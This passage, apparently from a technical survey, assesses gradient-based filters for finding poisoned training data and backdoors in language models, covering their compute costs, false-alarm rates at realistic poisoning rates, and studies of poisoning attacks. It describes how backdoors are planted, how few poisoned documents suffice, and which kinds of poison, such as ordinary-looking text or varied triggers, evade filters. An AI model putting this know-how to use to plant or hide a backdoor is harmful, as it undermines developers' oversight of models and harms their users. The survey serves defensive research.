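A defender who already knows the query doesn't need to store gradients. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a library with a mode that computes each training gradient, compares it with the fixed queries, saves the scores and discards the gradient. This needs little disk space and no lossy compression. It suits screening with a fixed set of anchors and investigating a single incident. Each new query requires another pass over the data, so storing gradients is better when the defender expects to run many queries over time.

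If there is a single fixed query, the defender might not need per-example gradients. By the first-order approximation, $g(z)\cdot g(q)$ is the rate at which the loss on $z$ changes as the parameters move along $g(q)$. The defender could estimate this rate by measuring the loss on every training example before and after a tiny move in that direction. These measurements could use large batches and would need no backward pass. Rounding errors would limit how small the move could be, especially in 16-bit arithmetic.

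Greater accuracy is also possible, but it takes more computation. Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 by checking their predictions against 400 retrained models. EK-FAC had a rank correlation of 0.26, and TrackStar, a projection method similar to LoGRA, had one of 0.18. MAGIC, which differentiates the query's loss back through every step of training, reached 0.98. It has to repeat the training run while saving its intermediate states, and each new query needs another pass back through the run. Quirke and colleagues used it on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens, but they trained only small added matrices, which made the gradients much smaller.

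Methods that use several checkpoints, as TracIn did to find the conditional backdoor, repeat the slowest step, the pass over the data, for each checkpoint. Five checkpoints would increase OLMo's 68 hours to 340.

### Using less of the network

The remaining way to save time is to compute less of each gradient. SimpleLoRIF, which Reddy and colleagues used to build SafeTulu, does this in three ways:

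- It computes gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, which has less than a tenth of OLMo's parameters.
- It uses only the last four blocks of the network. The forward pass still runs through the whole model, but the backward pass stops after those four.
- It omits the Hessian and keeps 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

With these savings, Reddy and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3 in 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours.

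Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing whether gradient similarity to the training data could predict which maths questions a model would start getting right after training. Two blocks gave an AUROC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little. They report a speed-up of 91.53%, which probably means the method processed almost twice as many examples per second. It would be hard to cut running time by 92% this way, since the forward pass alone normally accounts for about a third of the computation.

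Leaving out the lower layers is a risk, since Choe and colleagues cite earlier findings that a subset of layers doesn't capture an example's full influence. The maths test suggests the last four blocks are enough for one kind of ranking, but it doesn't show that they would reveal a backdoor stored in lower layers. Scores computed without the Hessian don't down-weight parameter directions that the rest of the data tightly constrains. Using another model's gradients also relies on both models learning in similar ways, which held for general safety but less reliably for bad advice.

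GradSentry computes gradients only for the output layer, so the backward pass can stop there. Zhao and colleagues report that it takes 99 to 209 seconds on each of their question-answering datasets, compared with 194 to 584 seconds for GraCeFul and 249 to 964 for CUBE. GradSentry keeps a single number per example, which takes little storage, but the defender can't use that number to trace a particular output back to training examples. The method also misses any signs of poisoning that appear only in lower layers.

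The next table converts the published times to GPU-seconds per example. The GPUs and text lengths differ, so only large gaps mean much.

| Method | Model that computes the gradients | GPU-seconds per example | Text length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRIF, small | 7 billion parameters | 0.11 | At most 1,024 tokens |
| LoRIF, small | 70 billion | 0.35 | At most 512 tokens |
| EOGP | 7 billion | 0.10 | About 500 tokens on average |
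| EOGP | 32 billion | 0.25 | About 500 tokens on average |
| SimpleLoRIF | 0.6 billion | 0.03 | Whole fine-tuning examples |
| GradSentry | 7 billion | 0.02–0.05 | Questions with short answers |

### Searching pretraining data

All of these timings are for datasets that are small by pretraining standards. Choe and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's pretraining dataset as 15 trillion tokens. The OLMo run covered at most 2.25 billion tokens, the total if all 2.2 million examples reached the 1,024-token limit. At the same time per token, 15 trillion tokens would take about 6,660 times as long, or roughly 450,000 GPU-hours on H200s. This would take a thousand GPUs 19 days. If the average example was half as long as the limit, these estimates would double.

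The small version of LoRIF would then store about 580 TB, and LoGRA almost 12,000 TB. LoRIF would take about 66 hours to process a thousand queries on one GPU, though a defender could split the work across many GPUs.

A full search would take about as much computation as one training pass over the same data. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or $6.3\times10^{23}$ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model and 15 trillion tokens. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H200's peak, would need 440,000 hours to do this. Since developers usually train on most pretraining data only once or a few times, a full search could nearly double the cost. Choe and colleagues likewise equate the gradient computation with one epoch of training, and say that this often costs more than $1 million for pretraining.

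For a 70-billion-parameter model, the Apertus timings imply about 2.9 million GPU-hours. This is probably too low, because many of the timed examples were likely shorter than the 512-token limit. If every example had reached that limit, each GPU would have had to sustain about 600 trillion operations per second.

Developers could avoid the extra pass by recording gradients during training, when the backward pass is happening anyway. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that LoGRA has to compute all the gradients again on the final model. Its own method, data value embedding, instead estimates how each example's effect carries through later training steps. *dattri-LLM* can also capture gradients from an existing training run without changes to the training code. Like TracIn's early checkpoints, such a record would include the gradients of poisoned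 examples before they shrink, but developers would have to plan for it before training and would still need to compress and store the gradients.

Another option is to search only part of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues sampled the data before computing influence scores, even though their models were only about the size of GPT-2. *STRIDE* (2026), which estimates influence by perturbing subsets of the data, tested models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. A 15-trillion-token dataset is about 820 times larger than the 18.2 billion tokens used there.

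Sampling works for studying broad patterns in the data but is a poor way to find rare poison. If 200 poisoned documents are spread through a pretraining set, a random 1% sample will contain two of them on average. Reddy and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a language model stays nearly constant as its dataset grows, so the poison becomes rarer as the search takes more compute. A first filter that uses little compute, based on text or activations, could narrow the search better than random sampling, but the gradient-based search would miss any poison the filter removed.

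## What the reported detection rates establish

Researchers have tested most filters for language-model training data on a few thousand examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. A real attacker may also need no more than a few hundred poisoned examples, but could hide them among millions of clean ones.

### How much poison an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents installed the backdoor at every size, while 100 were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%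 of the training tokens. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments covered only simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that it can. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. Some attacks still worked when 0.0005% of the set was poisoned, which is about 500,000 tokens and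 close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so this experiment doesn't test whether the amount of poisoned text an attack needs stays constant as datasets grow.

The pattern may not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack whose success depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the count. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, none of them gradient-based.

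### One poisoned example in 4,000

In tests on clean datasets, GradSentry kept an average of 97.17% of examples, so it wrongly flagged 2.83%. If a filter with that false positive rate caught all 250 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million, it would also flag about 28,300 clean ones, and less than 1% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. The table repeats the calculation for other dataset sizes.

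| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 250 | 134 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 2,823 | 8.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 28,293 | 0.88% |
| 10,000,000 | 250 | 282,993 | 0.09% |

Recall is 100% in every row. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same problem for poisoned documents in databases that a language model searches: when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false positive rate is extremely low. In the dataset of a million examples, a precision of 50% would require a false positive rate of about one in 4,000, or 0.025%.

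The results behind GradSentry's average also vary widely between datasets. It kept 99.94% of the clean examples in FreebaseQA, which would give a precision of 29% here, but only 89.36% of those in WebQA, which would give 0.2%. The FreebaseQA figure depends on about three wrongly flagged examples out of 5,000, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.18%, and the precision from 67% down to 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 4,000, researchers would need to test about 12,000 clean examples with no false positives, which is more than any of GradSentry's four test datasets contains.

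Balanced tests can make a filter look more useful than it is. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports recall at a false positive rate of at most 5%, on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. A filter with perfect recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 95% precision on a balanced set, but 0.5% precision if only 250 of a million examples were poisoned.

### When false alarms matter

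Low precision is often acceptable if the defender only wants to discard suspicious data. Losing 28,300 examples out of a million would probably do little harm, since Reddy and colleagues removed 20% of a fine-tuning dataset and largely preserved the model's abilities. It could do more harm if most of the false alarms were in one language or subject. In pretraining, missing the poison can be much worse than discarding clean text, because repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch, as *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out.

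The filter could also reduce the work of human reviewers. At one minute per example, checking the flagged examples would take about 480 hours, compared with 16,700 hours for the whole dataset. A second filter with the same rates would cut the false alarms to about 800 and raise precision to 24% if its errors were independent of the first filter's. Two gradient filters are unlikely to make independent errors. If both react to long answers, for instance, they will flag many of the same clean examples.

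A single flag is a poor reason to accuse the person who supplied the example, since more than 99% of flagged examples are clean. The share of a contributor's examples that are flagged would be better evidence. Among 1,000 clean examples from one contributor, the filter would flag about 28 on average. If 250 of the 1,000 were poisoned, it would flag about 271. A high rate would justify investigating the contributor, but not accusing them, because an honest contributor who writes unusual answers could also have one. This approach also requires reliable records of who supplied each example, which scraped web pages often lack.

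False alarms are hardest to accept when they block users. A service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would refuse 28,300 of them at GradSentry's average false alarm rate, and 50,000 at the 5% rate allowed in Gradient Cuff's main tests. Some users would face repeated refusals, because a detector that flags one harmless question about a sensitive subject will probably flag similar ones.

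### The poison that researchers plant

The main GraCeFul and GradSentry tests used 340 to 500 poisoned examples per dataset, which is realistic given Souly and colleagues' results, but the amount of clean data was unrealistically small. GradSentry's lowest poisoning rate was 1%, which is 40 times the rate in the example above. High rates are common in other studies too. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which uses influence scores to protect models that summarise text, tests rates of 5% to 20%.

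A lower poisoning rate could also change which threshold GradSentry uses. Its automatic threshold depends on a visible peak of high scores, which 250 poisoned examples in a million would hardly form. The filter would probably fall back on its fixed threshold, which works better for some models than others.

In the GraCeFul and GradSentry tests, every poisoned response contained the same malicious ending. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can work without such an obvious sign. Its poisoned examples are ordinary-looking stories and poems that mention something chosen by the attacker, such as a country or a year. The model learns to add this content whenever it gets a certain kind of writing task, so the attack needs no trigger. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, attack success exceeded 70% in 11 of 12 models under the most effective settings,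 and averaged 38.8% over all settings.

*PoisonForge* leaves testing defences to future work, so nobody yet knows how well gradient filters would detect this attack. The output-layer formula gives some reason to doubt that they would, because five mentions of a country in a 500-word story contribute only about 1% of the terms in the story's gradient. GradSentry might still flag the story, but if its score mainly reflects response length, it would also flag clean stories.

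Filters that look for unusual text performed poorly against a similar attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested them on 100 ordinary-looking poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean maths problems. Most filter configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378. The named filters were anomaly detectors and a language-model judge, so the result shows how ordinary the poison looked but doesn't predict how well a gradient filter would detect it.

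The best evidence for clean-label poisons comes from image classifiers, where EPIC and Delta-Influence both stopped attacks. The main tests of GraCeFul and GradSentry don't include comparable poisons, because every poisoned response contains a malicious link that a reader would notice.

If these filters were applied to pretraining data, clean documents could score as high as poisoned ones. A web document has no separate prompt and response, so the loss normally covers every token, and the token limit that may keep the entropy of short, clean answers low would no longer apply. Zhao and colleagues say that using GradSentry in pretraining needs further investigation. Souly and colleagues planted documents containing long stretches of random tokens, which a simple fluency check should find. Hu and colleagues' documents covered many topics and styles, and would be a much harder test of these filters.

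Detection rates also depend on when the loss is measured. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* ranked examples by their loss after two passes through the poisoned data. The poisoned examples had lower losses than the clean ones, giving AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000 on three datasets. An AUROC of zero means that reversing the ranking would separate the two groups perfectly. But a defender would have to know in advance whether to look for unusually high or low losses, which depends on whether the model has already learned the poison.

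### Broader tests of backdoor detectors

Researchers who look for backdoors in finished models have begun to use more varied tests. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) found that detectors that did well on standard benchmarks often did much worse when the attacker had trained the model on the poison more or less intensively than usual. The benchmarks did not reveal this weakness because they used typical training settings.

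In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and trained matching clean models for comparison. The backdoored models covered many combinations of trigger and goal, but most had a poisoning rate of 10%. No method the team tested reliably exposed every backdoor.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) used lower poisoning rates of 1% to 4.8% on 216 models. They varied the task, the planted content and the wording. In some models every poisoned response contained the same word or sentence, while in others the responses contained different words from the same category. They also tested clean fine-tuned models to count false alarms.

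These three studies test detectors of poisoned models, so their results are only weak evidence of how well gradients can find poisoned examples. Their designs would also suit tests of data filters, particularly the mix of fixed and varied responses. A test of a gradient filter should include far more clean data than the 1,000 examples in *Localize-and-Detect*, because false alarms outnumber correct detections when poison is rare. Results would be easier to compare if researchers agreed on which metrics to report. Fendley and colleagues found few standard metrics across tasks in their review of poisoning attacks.

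### Attackers who know the detector

GradSentry caught every poisoned example from Zhao and colleagues' informed attacker, across four datasets and two attack strengths. The researchers conclude that changes which preserve the backdoor also preserve its gradient signature, but every attack they tested kept the malicious ending. They acknowledge that they did not test attacks optimised directly against the score.

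Informed attackers have considerably weakened other detectors, including GradSafe and Dhaliwal and Shintre's simpler detector of adversarial images. Detectors that don't use gradients have similar problems. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that attackers who know a defence looks for outliers in a network's internal states can design poison that doesn't stand out there. Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence scores withstood an informed attacker better, although limited memory restricted that attacker.

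The order of events favours the defender more with poisoned data than with adversarial inputs. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must choose the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. The defender can also apply a filter that did not exist when the attacker acted. Someone who sends jailbreak prompts, however, can see the response and try again. If a detector catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. The detection rate per prompt therefore overstates the protection against a persistent attacker, unless the defender also acts on repeated alarms from the same account.

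### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no filter can recognise every backdoor. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these images became more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat worked as a backdoor trigger, but someone could also have innocently collected photographs of cats in hats.

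If an honest collector and an attacker produce identical datasets, every calculation on them, including every gradient, gives the same result. A filter that uses only the data and the model will therefore flag the same examples in both. To tell the two cases apart, the defender needs other information, such as where the images came from or what clean data should look like.

Backdoors can arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", although nobody had poisoned its training data. Such natural backdoors cause false alarms. According to *EX-RAY* (2021), up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round of a detection competition had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

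Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify four common ones:

- Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size.
- Poisoned examples don't improve the model's accuracy on clean ones. Some clean-label attacks break this assumption.
- The clean data contains enough examples of every feature that the model needs. Real datasets often fail this condition, because some useful features are rare.

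Gradient filters make their own assumptions too, and those behind SEVER and EPIC conflict.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the given label, on average, for examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is

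$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

the average effect of adding one more such example. This is close to what influence scores try to estimate. To illustrate the definition, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Their detection algorithm uses a faster approximation, and the underlying method has a theoretical guarantee when the assumption holds.

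The defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. The argument is that a stronger natural feature would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. But a clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and a defender who always removed the examples containing it could lose valuable data, such as most of the pictures in the "tennis ball" class.

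### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit for a different situation, in which a customer pays a dishonest company to train a model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the model's prediction on any input by slightly altering that input. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with access to its weights and training data. This includes gradient-based tests, since gradients can be computed efficiently.

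That proof covers two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. The company trains on honest data with the agreed algorithm but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for any kind of model, but only for a customer who can query the model without inspecting it, and who therefore could not compute gradients.

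The training data in these proofs is clean, so they don't show that poisoned data can be undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through poisoned data would "likely fail to be undetectable", citing spectral signatures. But they call a backdoor undetectable only if no efficient test can detect it, so a poison could be detectable by this definition and still get past the particular filter a defender uses.

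A backdoored classifier could also be indistinguishable from one that resists all small adversarial alterations to its inputs, even though someone with the key could alter any input to change its prediction. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider defences that don't require detection, such as adding random noise to every input, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are.

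### Raising the cost of an attack

A filter that misses some poisoned documents can still be useful, because the attacker may have to plant more of them. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. A filter that removed a random 60% of the 250 would leave only 100, so the attack would probably fail. To get 250 documents past a filter with 90% recall, an attacker would need to plant about 2,500, or about 25,000 if recall were 99%. Planting that many takes more work and gives the defender more chances to notice the attack.

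This calculation holds only if the filter misses poisoned examples at random. If it misses a whole type of poison, an attacker who uses that type needs no more documents than they would without the filter. Most of the recall figures come from tests on one type of poison at a time, so they can't be used to estimate how many extra documents an attacker would need if they were free to choose another type.

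Sometimes an attack that is harder to detect is also less effective. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* notes that its detector becomes less sensitive when the attacker plants fewer documents, but that the attack also becomes less effective. It therefore presents the detector as a first line of defence against high-impact attacks.

However, making poison less conspicuous doesn't always weaken it. In *PoisonForge*, varying the planted words made the attack weaker for people's names but stronger for years. Hu and colleagues had far more success with a trigger made of ordinary text than with a rare string of symbols. A filter that stops only conspicuous attacks could therefore miss some of the most effective ones.
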